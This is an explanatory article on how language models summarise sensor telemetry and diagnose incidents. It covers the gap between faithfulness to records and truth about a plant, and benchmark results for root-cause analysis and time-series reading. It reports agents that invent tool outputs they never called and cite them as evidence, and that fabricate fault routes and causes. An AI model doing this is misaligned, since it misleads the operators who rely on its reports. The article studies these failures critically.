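# Keeping language models faithful to sensor data and system state

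## What does it mean for a model's account of a system to be grounded?

Telemetry is the stream of measurements and event records that a system sends out about itself. For software, the *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source monitoring project, lists traces (the path of one request through many programs), metrics (numbers sampled over time) and logs (time-stamped messages). A waterworks or gas turbine sends out levels, temperatures, vibration readings and alarms. Engineers call the hardware and software that monitor or control such equipment operational technology, a term that NIST, the US standards institute, also applies to building automation and transport systems.

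People collect telemetry to learn the system state, which is the actual condition of the system at a given time, whether or not any sensor shows it. Nobody observes that state directly. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this for AI agents. The true state *s* is hidden, the agent receives a partial observation *o*, and it uses its observations to maintain a belief *b* about what is going on. An operator reading gauges also has to infer the system's state from partial observations.

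Companies now use large language models to present telemetry to readers. IBM's system for maintenance departments turns work orders, meter histories and alerts into a short summary of a machine's condition. *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (O'Donncha, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by IBM researchers, reports running it on about 1,500 assets at 14 sites. Practitioners estimated that an engineer needs 20 to 30 minutes to gather the same facts for one asset, while the system takes 15 to 30 seconds. GE Vernova has put an operator assistant into two gas power plants. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026), the company's account of that work, recommends that the model interpret questions and explain results while conventional software retrieves the technical evidence.

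The American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, say in *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (2025) that language models typically run in the business network, where they may work on data exported from the plant, while simpler predictive models run closer to the equipment. The agencies also warn that language models can fabricate data and "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in the plant. Shyalika, Patel and Sheth (2026), who propose their own system in *IndustryAssetEQA*, write that maintenance assistants already in use routinely give generic explanations with weak ties to the telemetry.

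Grounding means tying what a model states to evidence about the system, so that a reader can trace each claim to data. How much this helps depends on where the data came from.

### One reading, from the tank to the sentence

In this example, a water tank, T1, has a high alarm at 190 cm. At 14:02 the water is 180.0 cm deep. The level transmitter has drifted out of calibration and reads 4.0 cm too high, and electrical noise adds another 0.3 cm, so it sends 184.3. A controller reads this value and passes it through the plant's supervisory software to the historian, the database that keeps time-stamped readings. The historian stores the row "T1, level, 184.3 cm, 14:02:00".

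An operator now asks the assistant whether T1 is all right. Ordinary software fetches the latest row and the alarm limit and adds both as text to the prompt with the question. The prompt is all the text the model receives. The model answers, "T1 is at 184 cm, about 6 cm below its high alarm," but the real margin is 10 cm.

Klymenko (2026), in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, writes everything up to the stored record as one equation:

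y = D( h(x) + b + n )

Here x is the physical quantity, h is how the instrument measures it, b is the instrument's bias, and n is its noise. D is any change the data path makes to the value, and there should be none. For T1, x is 180.0, b is 4.0, n is 0.3, and D leaves the value unchanged, so y is 184.3.

The last step, from prompt to sentence, has no such equation. A language model splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for every token that might come next, picks one, appends it, and repeats. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* (2026) explains to laboratory scientists that the model predicts plausible continuations and does not retrieve verified facts. A row from the historian enters this process only if the surrounding software fetches it. Suppose the 14:03 reading is missing and the operator asks for it. "184.2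 cm" is a likely continuation because it fits the neighbouring values and the form of the question, even though no sensor sent it.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a *Nature* paper largely from OpenAI, gives a mathematical reason to expect this sort of invention. It proves that after the first stage of training, a model produces false statements at a rate at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misjudge whether a given statement is valid. Models learn spelling because it follows patterns, but birthdays follow none. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the theory predicts errors on at least a fifth of birthday questions. A tank level at 14:03 today is a more extreme case, since it appears in no training text and the model can get it only from the prompt.

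Later training reduces such errors, but most benchmarks favor models that guess. They give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. If a wrong answer lost *L* points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeded *L*/(1+*L*), which is 75% for a penalty of three points. Kalai and colleagues cite the results of two OpenAI models from 2025 on a test of short factual questions. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors than o4-mini, which got more than three quarters of the questions wrong, but o4-mini still scored slightly higher on accuracy.

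### Three gaps

The operator's sentence can part from the tank in three places.

The first gap lies between sensor and plant. T1's transmitter sends 184.3 while the water stands at 180.0.

The second gap is between the record and the sensor. If the link to the historian stalls at 14:02 and the tank then drains, the transmitter may be sending 171.0 by 14:10 while the latest stored row still holds 184.3. Software can also alter a value in transit. Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, describes fixing such defects in Eclipse Milo, an open-source library that carries industrial data. The library converted certain large whole numbers incorrectly, so a reading could change even when the instrument was working correctly.

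The third is between the model's sentence and the record in its prompt. For example, the prompt contains 184.3 and the model writes 148, or the model writes that the level has been rising since noon when the prompt contains only one row.

Grounding techniques mostly close this third gap. They trace a sentence back to a row in the historian, but no further. Klymenko's software for explaining faults uses a simple version, a rule that any figure in the model's text must equal a figure in the supplied facts, allowing for rounding to the digits written. The supplied figure for T1 is 184.3 cm, so "184 cm" passes because it is within the 0.5 cm that rounding to a whole number allows. "185 cm" fails, and so does "180 cm", even though it is the correct depth, because neither matches the supplied figure.

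A more capable model can sometimes detect from the record that the transmitter is inaccurate, but there is a hard limit. Klymenko proves that a rise in the water and an equal jump in the transmitter's bias produce readings with exactly the same statistical distribution, so no test on that one channel can distinguish them better than chance. The software receives only the sum of level, bias and noise, and the sum alone is not enough to determine which term grew. The same limit applies to any language model whose prompt holds only those readings, however capable it is.

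Information about the plant that is not in the level record can help distinguish an instrument fault from a real change in the water level. In the tank that Klymenko simulates, the pump can move the level by at most 0.075 cm per second. If the reading jumps 4 cm within five seconds, the instrument must be at fault, because the pump could have moved the level less than 0.4 cm in that time. Over a minute, the pump could have moved it 4.5 cm, so the same 4 cm change could be real or a fault. A second sensor that measures the rate of change would eventually show whether a slow drift came from the water or the instrument.

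### Faithful and true

Faithfulness is agreement between a model's statement and the data it was given. Truth, for this purpose, is agreement with the system state. The two come apart as soon as the record is wrong:

| Sentence about T1 at 14:02 | Agrees with the record (184.3 cm) | Agrees with the tank (180.0 cm) |
|---|---|---|
| "The level is 184 cm." | yes | no |
| "The level is 180 cm." | no | yes |
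| "The level is 148 cm." | no | no |
| "The latest stored reading is 184.3 cm." | yes | yes |

The last sentence is safe because it describes only the record and leaves the reader to decide whether to trust the transmitter.

A model's explanation can be faithful to its source and still be wrong, as Klymenko measured in October 2026. Conventional fault detectors diagnosed the cause of 260 simulated incidents, and four small open models (Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B, and Qwen2.5 in 7B and 32B versions) put the diagnoses into words. The detectors got the cause wrong in 26 incidents, and every explanation of those incidents that passed the software's checks repeated the wrong cause. The models were about two years old or more, but a newer one would have done no better in this arrangement, because the checks reject any text that names a different cause from the detectors'.

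A statement can be true without being faithful. Suppose the assistant correctly adds that T1's transmitter is overdue for calibration, although nothing in the prompt mentions calibration. The model would have produced the same remark about a transmitter serviced that morning. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) formalises the difference between truth and faithfulness for question answering. Under a faithfulness criterion, an answer fails if it contains a claim that the reference text does not support. Under the paper's criterion of factual correctness, an answer fails only if a claim contradicts the reference or is a specific falsehood. A true addition that the reference lacks therefore fails the first criterion and passes the second. The second criterion assumes that the reference is right, which is reasonable for a quiz but unsafe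 in a plant, because a record may be faulty and a sentence that contradicts it may be true.

This ambiguity appears throughout the literature on hallucination, the common word for a model's fluent falsehoods. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that receives a passage giving Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional. A researcher who works on summaries would count this as a hallucination because it contradicts the source, but one who tests general knowledge would not. The paper proposes that every evaluation should name its reference "world". For T1, that reference could be either the historian's record or the actual water. A vendor who promises 40% fewer hallucinations has nearly always measured against the historian or something like it.

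### Counting unsupported claims

The most direct measure of the third gap is the unsupported claim rate, the share of a model's statements that the supplied evidence does not back:

unsupported claim rate = unsupported statements / all statements

O'Donncha and colleagues test IBM's maintenance system by measuring the fraction of statements in a report that are unsupported. A report with twelve statements, three of them unsupported, scores 0.25. Both insights and recommendations count as statements, and a second language model judges whether each one is supported.

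A low rate shows only that the third gap is small. An account that faithfully repeats T1's 184.3 cm scores zero, and so does one with hardly any content. Klymenko rated ten explanations by the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, and found no unsupported claims, but eight of them only restated what the named type of fault means, without using the evidence. To detect such empty accounts, O'Donncha and colleagues also count the statements that refer to concrete components, faults or maintenance details.

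### How the links multiply

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the sensor matches the plant with probability 0.99, the record matches the sensor with probability 0.98, and the sentence matches the record with probability 0.95. If the three links fail independently, all of them hold with probability

0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 0.92

A flawless model would raise this figure only to 0.97. Both figures are for a single reading. At the lower figure, a summary that draws on ten readings, each with its own independent chain, has every link intact only about 44% of the time.

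The links may well not fail independently. Ghorbani, Suleimenova and colleagues, who build monitoring software for fleets of connected devices, argue in *Trustworthy Data Foundations for AI-Driven Analytics in Distributed IoT* (2026) that missing or malformed signals push a model to fill the gaps with plausible guesses. A break in the second link then makes a break in the third more likely. A power dip could also disrupt a transmitter and the network at the same time.

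For a single reading, dependence between the links hardly changes the chance that all of them hold. The three failure rates add up to 8%, so that chance is at least 92%, and it is at most 95%, the figure for the weakest link. Dependence does change when the failures occur. A model that is faithful 96.5% of the time on intact records and 20% of the time on broken ones still averages about 95%, but its failures would cluster in the hours when data go missing. Those are often the hours when something has gone wrong and an operator is asking about it.

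### The main safeguards

Most safeguards in use address whether the model's statement matches the record. Data-quality checks test whether the record itself is accurate, and a person who can measure the system another way can test this too.

- A perception stage is a separate component that turns images or signals into readings or labels before the language model reasons about them.
- An evidence packet is a compact summary that ordinary code computes from the raw data and hands to the model in their place.
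- A typed query lets the model ask for a figure in a fixed format, while a database or tested code works out the answer.
- Retrieval augmentation searches manuals, rules or past incidents and adds the matches to the prompt.
- Data-quality checks look for stale, missing or impossible values before the model sees them.
- Automatic verification compares the finished text with the evidence and blocks or flags what does not match.
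- Human review puts a person between the account and any action, preferably one who can check it against something else: CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest training staff to use vibration, temperature or voltage readings, or their own senses.

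## How does a model's account come apart from the system's real condition?

In the tank example, ordinary software chose the row and the model wrote one sentence about it. Larger jobs go to agents, programs in which a language model decides what to look up, reads the result, and decides what to look up next. An agent that has access to accurate and complete data can still describe the system wrongly, because it chooses which data to read and how to interpret them.

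Much of the evidence on this comes from root-cause analysis, the task of finding the fault that started a failure rather than the symptoms it produced elsewhere. If a database slows down, the web shop that depends on it also slows down and payments time out. All three raise alarms, but only the database needs repair.

### The OpenRCA benchmark

In *OpenRCA*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a public test of this skill that many later studies reuse. It holds 335 failures from three enterprise systems (a telecom database, a bank and an online market) and over 68 GB of their metrics, logs and traces. Each question gives a half-hour window in which something failed. The model must identify when the fault began, the component where it began, the reason (such as heavy disk reads), or some combination of these. An answer earns a point only if every requested element is right, with one minute's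 tolerance on the time. The prompt lists all the possible components and reasons, so a model cannot lose the point by wording them differently.

The telemetry is far too long for a prompt, so Xu and colleagues built an agent with two parts. A Controller reasons about the incident and writes instructions in plain language. An Executor turns each instruction into Python code, runs it on the telemetry, and returns the results. With this agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 11.34% of the cases, the best result in the original paper. It solved about 17% of the questions that required one element and none of those that required three.

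That figure is now out of date. Gopal and Krishnan ran the same agent with GPT-5.2 in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (July 2026). Their scores for the separate systems work out to 74 of the 335 cases solved, or 22%. They also cite RCAFlow, a 2026 system that turns troubleshooting documents into workflows. With the DeepSeek-V3 model and a file of fault-handling rules, RCAFlow solved between 34% and 47% of the cases, depending on the system being diagnosed. All these models are older than the best ones on sale in late 2026, which may well score higher.

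### Twelve pitfalls in 1,675 runs

A score does not tell an engineer where an investigation went wrong. Kim, Park and colleagues, in *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, ran the OpenRCA agent on all 335 cases with each of five models from 2025, which made 1,675 runs of about 11 steps each. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 12.5% of the cases, and the worst, Claude Sonnet 4, solved 3.9%. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, then read the records of the runs and answered yes-or-no questions about them, such as whether the agent had skipped a relevant component. The researchers checked its classifications. (A program run by Upstage and Amazon's cloud division helped to fund the work, and Upstage makes one of the five models, Solar Pro 2.)

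They sorted the failures into twelve types. One run can contain several.

| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Overall rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination in interpretation | The agent reads a meaning into the data that the values do not have | 71.2% of runs | 66.9–79.5% |
| Incomplete exploration | It skips relevant components or metrics | 63.9% of runs | 53.7–73.5% |
| Symptom as cause | It blames a component that only shows the effects | 39.9% of runs | 34.2–45.4% |
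| Code generation error | Its code fails to run correctly | 27.2% of runs | 1.8–65.5% |
| Limited telemetry coverage | It relies on one kind of data, usually metrics | 26.9% of runs | 12.2–39.3% |
| Timestamp error | It analyzes the wrong period, mostly through time-zone mistakes | 23.3% of runs | 14.0–33.9% |
| No cross-validation | It accepts a finding without checking another source | 18.6% of runs | 11.9–35.4% |
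| Instruction-code mismatch | The Executor's code answers a different question from the Controller's | 18.8% of steps | 0.5–25.5% |
| Meaningless repetition | The Controller repeats an instruction that has already failed | 8.3% of steps | 0–17.6% |
| Misattributed evidence | The Controller misunderstands what the Executor's result represents | 3.4% of steps | 0–6.4% |
| Step limit reached | The agent runs out of steps | 4.1% of runs | 0–10.4% |
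| Out of memory | The session crashes | 2 of 41 bank cases | not broken down |

Some of these failures become rare with a stronger model. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote faulty code in 1.8% of its runs, and its Controller and Executor almost never miscommunicated. But it misinterpreted data in 66.9% of its runs and left relevant data unexamined in 68.4%, slightly more than the average.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the shared agent design, more than any one model, causes the most common failures. The experiment cannot establish this, because all five models used the same design, and a weakness common to language models of that generation would produce the same pattern. GPT-5.2 scored higher in the same agent, which suggests that the model matters too, although Gopal and Krishnan did not count how often it misread the data.

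### The same task without the data work

An agent on OpenRCA has to write code, detect anomalies and reason about causes, and a mistake in any of these can make its answer wrong. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) tested the reasoning separately. Conventional software first reduced the telemetry to a list of alerts. The researchers also built a knowledge graph of each system, a database of its services and machines with labeled links such as "hosted on". The model then had to name the three most likely faults, giving each one's location, type, and a path through the graph along which the fault could have spread.

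They tested six open models, from Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters to Command R+ with 104 billion, on 148 failures from OpenRCA's online market and 152 from a smaller system. Each model worked in up to three ways: answering in one pass with all the information in the prompt, alternating between reasoning and looking things up, and writing a plan and then carrying it out. The 48,000 runs took 228 days of computing time.

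Accuracy was still low. The best model, Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters, had the correct location and type among its three answers in at most 36% of runs on the smaller system and 9% on the online market. Random guessing would give 6% and 0.4%. Letting the model look things up hardly changed these figures, and small models often did worse.

More data did not always help. Withholding the metric alerts made most models 7 to 15 percentage points worse at locating the fault, but withholding the traces usually improved their accuracy. Models that had the traces tended to follow the calls between services and ignore other links, such as two services running on the same machine.

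GPT-5 then searched 3,073 of the runs for 16 kinds of reasoning failure and found an average of four to six per run. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 of these judgments and found them reliable. Four failures were most clearly associated with wrong answers: settling on one explanation too soon, repeating steps without progress, choosing evidence arbitrarily, and failing to revise a belief that later evidence contradicted. A run with any of these was at least 45% less likely to contain the right answer than a run without it. This is a correlation, and a hard incident could cause both the bad reasoning and the wrong answer.

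### How the failures happen

Models often invent information they have not looked up. Riddell and colleagues gave their agents tools for querying the knowledge graph, but the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 explored the graph in only 23.4% of the runs in which it could alternate between reasoning and lookup. It still had to state how each fault had spread, so it made up routes. On the smaller system, only 2% of these runs contained a route that existed in the graph, compared with 24% when the model's prompt included the whole graph. Some agents also invented the output of a tool they had not called and cited it as evidence, by the same process that produces "184.2 cm" for a missing tank reading.

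Telling an agent to look for the earliest anomaly may make its diagnoses worse, even though a cause comes before its effects. Gopal and Krishnan, of the Indian company QpiAI, built an agent and told it to prefer the component that had misbehaved earliest. On one part of the online market, 53% of the start times it gave fell exactly on the edge of the half-hour window, where no fault in the benchmark can begin. When they deleted only that instruction and reran the cases, the share fell to 15%, the median error in the start time fell from 700 seconds to 34, and the number of cases solved rose from 11 to 19 of 78. They suspect that the first readings in a window often still show the previous fault, but they have not tested this explanation. The comparison also rests on a single run of the version without the instruction.

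An agent has to trace a fault back through the system to avoid mistaking a symptom for the cause. Xu and colleagues describe a run in which Claude did this. In the bank's telemetry for a half-hour in March 2021, it found abnormal readings in several components, including two databases and an application server called Tomcat01. Claude followed the most common chain of calls, saw that it ended with Tomcat01 calling itself repeatedly, and correctly named that server rather than the databases. It then read the server's logs and concluded that the network was losing packets, but the recorded reason was network latency. The answer still received full marks because the question asked only for the component.

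Agents also stop too early. The OpenRCA prompt lists every family of metrics, but Kim and colleagues describe agents that examined only processor load and never queried the network metrics. In the original OpenRCA experiments, agents gave about half of their answers within ten steps, and longer investigations were generally more accurate. Agents can also fail to finish. In *Executable Ground Truth*, C and Yashwanth asked six models to find and repair the faulty source file behind each of five incidents. The three models with reasoning enabled repaired all five, while the three without it repaired one each, mostly because they never finished.

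### An outdated picture

An agent's picture of the system comes from what it has already read, so it can go out of date over a long session. An agent that read T1's level as 184 cm at 14:02 may still be using that value at 14:40. The historian may have a newer, accurate row by then, but the agent has to fetch it.

Kim and colleagues found a version of this problem in the agent's own workspace. The Python session keeps every table the agent has loaded, but the agent cannot see what is in memory. In two of 41 bank cases, it reloaded data it already had, or failed to release data it no longer needed, until the session crashed. The Controller also repeated instructions that had failed, because it did not share the Executor's history. Riddell and colleagues describe a corresponding failure, in which a model keeps a claim after a tool has returned evidence against it.

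These experiments probably understate the danger, because OpenRCA consists of recordings of past incidents and nothing in the system changes while the agent works. A run can reveal that an agent ignored new evidence, but it doesn't test whether the agent would notice a pump starting or a colleague restarting a server.

*ORCA-Bench*, which Traversal built with researchers from Cornell Tech and Columbia, comes closer to real conditions. It tests agents on 1,079 incidents with expert-validated answers, giving them live telemetry from 19 services and the full source code. It also includes tasks in which nothing has failed, to check whether agents will report that there is no incident. The best models found the right cause about 25% of the time, and models invented an implausible cause in up to 40% of incidents. Those figures do not separate stale beliefs from other errors. Traversal sells software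 for investigating incidents, so it benefits when general-purpose agents score badly.

### What fixed the failures, and what did not

Kim and colleagues first tried better instructions, testing two new prompts with Claude Sonnet 4 on 70 bank cases. Neither meaningfully improved its diagnoses. One prompt required an explicit hypothesis for each family of metrics. The agent then looked at metrics it had previously ignored, but misread them about as often as before. The other prompt described the common pitfalls and told the agent to avoid them. The agent acknowledged these warnings in its reasoning and then made the same mistakes.

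Having the agent's two parts, the Controller and the Executor, share more information worked better. The Executor had originally returned only a prose summary. In the new design, it also returned its code and complete output, including error messages, and it received the Controller's full analysis. Communication failures fell by about 14 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and 15 for Claude Sonnet 4. Each step used about a quarter more text, but the agents needed 22% fewer steps and finished 22% sooner.

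On 41 bank cases, correct diagnoses rose from zero to two for GPT-5 mini, from one to three for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from two to three for Solar Pro 2. These gains are so small that they could be luck. A monitor that restarted the session and warned the Controller when memory use was high eliminated all the crashes.

Nothing in these trials reduced the most common failure, misinterpreting the data. Kim and colleagues propose a separate module that checks the agent's interpretation against the raw data, but they did not build one.

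### Made-up causes from thin reports

An agent on OpenRCA can search for evidence, but many assistants receive only a short description of an incident and still have to name a cause. In *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) tested this in October with 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. They removed any sentence that revealed the cause, had GPT-4.1 condense the rest, and asked eight models to explain the failure.

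They then manually checked 375 of the explanations from GPT-4.1 and two open models. Only 99 (26.4%) were right, and seven of those matched the recorded cause precisely. Of the 276 wrong answers, 84 contained fabricated facts and 73 used faulty reasoning. The models declined to name a cause only 16 times, although a summary of symptoms is often not enough to determine their cause.

For five and a half hours in July 2022, Google's customers could not attach files to their support requests because of a configuration change in a load balancer, the equipment that distributes traffic among servers. In a typical wrong answer, a model attributed the problem to "a failure in the file upload functionality", probably due to "the backend service, API, or database". The first phrase restates the symptom, and the second covers most of what could go wrong in any web service, so an engineer would not know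 where to start.

The usual automatic scores reward such an answer. They compare the model's text with the reference text by counting shared words and phrases or, in BERTScore, by comparing numerical representations of the words' meanings. Descriptions of causes often have the form "A happened because of B", where A is the symptom. The model can copy A from the report and earn credit for the overlap even when B is wrong, which is how the file-upload answer scored well.

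The averages are just as uninformative. GPT-4.1's BERTScore was about 80 to 82 out of 100 for all five providers, but only 34 of its 125 hand-checked explanations were correct. Ministral 8B, the weakest model on most measures, still scored between 77 and 79. A vendor could quote 80% similarity for a system whose explanations are wrong nearly three times in four. An honest statement that the report does not reveal the cause would share few words with the reference and probably score worse than a guess.

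### Causes that the data may not reveal

OpenRCA avoids this problem by checking exact answers, but this works only if the answers can be recovered from the telemetry. Traversal's *OpenRCA Isn't Root Cause Analysis* argues that some cannot, and describes three cases from the bank. In one, the recorded cause is high memory use in a database from 14:57, but memory use was about 98% before, during and after that time, so the telemetry shows no fault beginning then. In another, 13 components behave abnormally, and the one in the answer key has fewer anomalies than many of the others. In the third, the supposedly faulty component behaves almost exactly like its twin, and its response time improves during the incident.

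The problem arises because engineers often create test failures by injecting faults, and they record each fault whether or not it has a noticeable effect. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) describes a dataset that began with 9,152 injected faults and kept the 1,430 validated as failures with a visible effect on users. Xu and colleagues knew of the risk and had three engineers check whether the telemetry pointed to each recorded cause, which cut the benchmark from 412 cases to 335. If Traversal is right, some of the remaining cases still have recorded causes that the telemetry doesn't point to.

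Traversal's three examples are too few to establish a rate. Gopal and Krishnan provide a partial one. They found that in 69 of 70 cases from the online market, the component named in the answer key showed at least one abnormal metric, and in 65 it did so near the recorded start time. They already knew the answers when they checked, so these figures are upper limits. A component can also behave abnormally without standing out from a dozen others, which is Traversal's complaint about its second example. Gopal and Krishnan did not run this check on the bank, the source of all three of Traversal's examples.

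The effect on a score is easy to work out. Suppose that a share *u* of the answers cannot be recovered, that an agent solves a share *a* of the rest, and that it guesses the unrecoverable ones correctly with probability *g*. Then

score = (1 − *u*) × *a* + *u* × *g*

If a tenth of the answers were unrecoverable and GPT-5.2 guessed none of them correctly, its 22% score would mean that it solved about 24% of the solvable cases. Bad labels could reduce a true accuracy of 90% to that score only if about three quarters of the answers were unrecoverable, and nothing in the evidence suggests that. The criticism matters more as scores rise. With a tenth of the answers unrecoverable, a perfect investigator would score only about 90%, and any higher score would come from lucky guesses or quirks of the benchmark.

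The bank has 14 possible components, so a random guess is right about 7% of the time when a question asks only for the component. In *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) found that a simple rule, blaming the component with the most abnormal metrics, beat three published diagnostic methods that do not use language models on OpenRCA when partly correct answers received credit. When only complete answers counted, all three published methods scored zero on one part of the online market.

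The most faithful answer for the database whose memory use never changed would be that the telemetry shows no new fault. OpenRCA gives that answer no points, the same as an invented cause.

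## How well do language models read raw sensor data?

The agents that Kim and colleagues studied failed most often by misinterpreting data they had already fetched. Other researchers have tested data reading on its own by giving a model a time series (measurements in time order) and asking what the series contains.

### Eight readings, worked by hand

Suppose tank T1 sends a level every five minutes. The prompt gives the start time, 14:00, the interval, and eight readings in centimeters:

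184.3, 184.1, 184.6, 185.9, 187.2, 188.8, 188.1, 187.5

An operator asks how the level has changed, and the model answers, "The level has been rising and peaked at 188.8 cm at 14:30."

The trend is right for the period as a whole. The first three readings average 184.3 cm and the last three 188.1 cm, so a model could misread several values and still get the direction right. The peak value is right too, because the model only had to copy it from the list. But the time is wrong. The peak is the sixth reading, and the first came at 14:00, so only five intervals had passed:

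14:00 + 5 × 5 minutes = 14:25

The model multiplied by six. It also said the level "has been rising," which is out of date because the level has been falling since 14:25. The level rose over the whole series but fell over the last ten minutes.

The model can just as easily get the value wrong. If it copies the next reading and gives the peak as 188.1 cm, the trend is still right, but the margin below T1's 190 cm alarm appears to be 1.9 cm instead of the actual 1.2 cm.

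### Text, plots and encoders

The simplest way to give a model these readings is to write them into the prompt as text. Text keeps every digit, unless the software rounds the values or cuts off a series that is too long, but it does not show the shape of the series. A reading such as 188.8 may reach the model as three tokens ("188", "." and "8"), and the model has to work out that it is the sixth reading and the highest.

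Reading raw sensor data gets harder for language models as the series grows. Sen, Gottesman and colleagues (2025), who built the BEDTime benchmark, lengthened series by adding interpolated points, and the accuracy of models that read text declined. The extra decimals caused part of the decline. Multiplying the values by 100 to make them whole numbers helped every model except one.

Software can also draw the series as a line chart for a model that accepts images. The chart shows the shape clearly but rounds each reading to the nearest pixel. If T1's axis runs from 0 to 200 cm over 400 pixels, each pixel covers half a centimeter, and the 1.2 cm margin below the alarm is about two pixels high. The chart also loses detail in time. If it is 800 pixels wide and covers a day of one-second readings, each column of pixels holds 108 readings, so the chart cannot show when a spike occurred within those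 108 seconds.

The third method uses an encoder, a trained network that turns the series into vectors (lists of numbers) that the language model processes alongside the words of the prompt. What an encoder loses depends on its design. Many designs first normalize each series, for example by rescaling it to run from 0 to 1:

z = (x − min) / (max − min)

T1's readings become 0.04, 0, 0.11, 0.38, 0.66, 1, 0.85 and 0.72. Multiplying all the original readings by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, would give the same list. A tank with a tenth of T1's level at every moment would therefore produce the same input, so the encoder's output could not show that T1 was close to its alarm.

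Designers usually restore the missing scale as text. *Twice Upon a Time* (Zisling, Nochumsohn and colleagues, 2026) lists three specialized models, ChatTS, OpenTSLM and TS-Reasoner, that normalize each series and supply its scale separately. In *MMTS-Bench*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much that text contributes by training small versions of ChatTS with and without a line giving the offset, scale, length, minimum, maximum and end values of the series. Adding the line raised the share of series for which the model chose the right description from 21% to 46%.

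### A particle accelerator in one vector

*Toward Particle Accelerator Machine State Embeddings* (Mayet, Hellert and colleagues, 2025) presents a first version of an experiment that encodes a whole machine rather than a single signal. The machine is the European XFEL, an X-ray laser near Hamburg that runs on a particle accelerator.

The researchers started from snapshots of the control system, each with about 15,000 pairs of an address and a value. An address names the facility, device, location and property, and the value might be a magnet current. Filtering left about 5,000 pairs. One network turned each pair into a vector of 1,000 numbers, and a second combined these vectors into a single one of the same length. They trained the second network to sort snapshots by the energy of the X-ray pulse (three classes), the energy of each photon (30 classes) and the energy of the electrons (20 classes).

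An adapter then fed this vector into four layers of Mistral 7B, a small open language model. The team trained the adapter on 2,700 snapshots, about a year of operation, with descriptions that Llama 3 70B wrote.

The vector has far fewer numbers than the snapshot has readings, so it is unlikely to preserve them all. Training optimized the vector to separate the classes, so it could omit a magnet current that did not help separate them.

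In one published example, with the vector's influence at 0.2, the setting used in training, the model correctly reported below-median performance, photons of 6.0 keV and pulses of 0.5 mJ. At 0.18, it still reported below-median performance but gave the output as "6.0 mJ", combining the number from one reading with the unit of another. It also placed a suspected fault in the X-ray-producing magnets at 2,400–2,437 meters along the machine, rather than the 2,363–2,394 meters it had given at 0.2. At 0.1, it replied that it had no access to live data and added that a well-maintained machine was probably running optimally.

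The correct answer is weak evidence that the method works, because it nearly repeats the description in the training data and the model may have memorized it. Mayet and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and they say the most important next step is to find a suitable measure.

### Plots for shape, text for calculation

BEDTime tests whether models can match a time series to a description of its shape or write a description themselves. Its five datasets contain 46,843 pairs of series and descriptions, including series of stock prices and the heart rates of newborns in intensive care. Sen and colleagues tested 17 models on the benchmark.

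Models did better with plots than with text in almost every test. On synthetic series of 2,048 points, GPT-5.4-mini picked the right description from four options 98% of the time when given a plot and 76% when given text. On stock prices with only 12 points, it scored 73% with a plot and 61% with text. These questions are fairly easy because the wrong options were chosen to differ as much as possible from the right one.

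Writing a description was harder. Three people rated descriptions of the long synthetic series. When GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had a plot, it identified the patterns correctly in 89% of its descriptions but put them in the right place in only 75%. When it read the series as text instead, the figures were 36% and 23%. Accuracy with plots fell as the researchers made the images coarser, and some small models failed much sooner than GPT-5.4-mini.

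Text does better when the question requires calculation. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TSRBench*, tested more than 30 models on 4,125 questions from 14 fields, using both real and simulated series. GPT-5 was the best, and its scores show how the better input changes with the task:

| Skill | Text | Plot | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing patterns | 75.7% | 83.6% | 84.9% |
| Judging noise | 62.1% | 72.4% | 72.4% |
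| Detecting anomalies | 61.2% | 69.8% | 61.2% |
| Calculating with the values | 72.2% | 64.0% | 72.0% |
| Finding which series drives another | 55.3% | 37.0% | 50.3% |
| Putting events in order | 68.8% | 68.1% | 68.8% |
| Forecasting values | 37.8% | 38.8% | 37.8% |
| Choosing the best of several procedures | 32.0% | 30.0% | 34.3% |
| All 15 tasks | 55.5% | 52.4% | 55.6% |

GPT-5 ran at a low reasoning setting here, which probably lowered its scores. The smaller GPT-5-mini gained 7.2 percentage points when Yu and colleagues raised that setting. Larger models generally did better on every group of tasks except prediction, where size made no clear difference.

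Models often solved different questions from text than from plots, but GPT-5 gained almost nothing from having both. Gemini 2.5 Pro did benefit on the real-world questions in MMTS-Bench, scoring 68% from text, 72% from plots and 76% from both. An engineer choosing an input format would therefore have to test it on the model the plant will use.

### Finding one reading

One test in *CaTS-Bench* (Zhou, Yashwante and colleagues, 2025) checks for the same kind of error as the one in T1's peak time. Models receive a list of values, the time of the first value and a later time, and must identify the value at that later time. This requires accurate counting, but almost no arithmetic and no knowledge of the subject.

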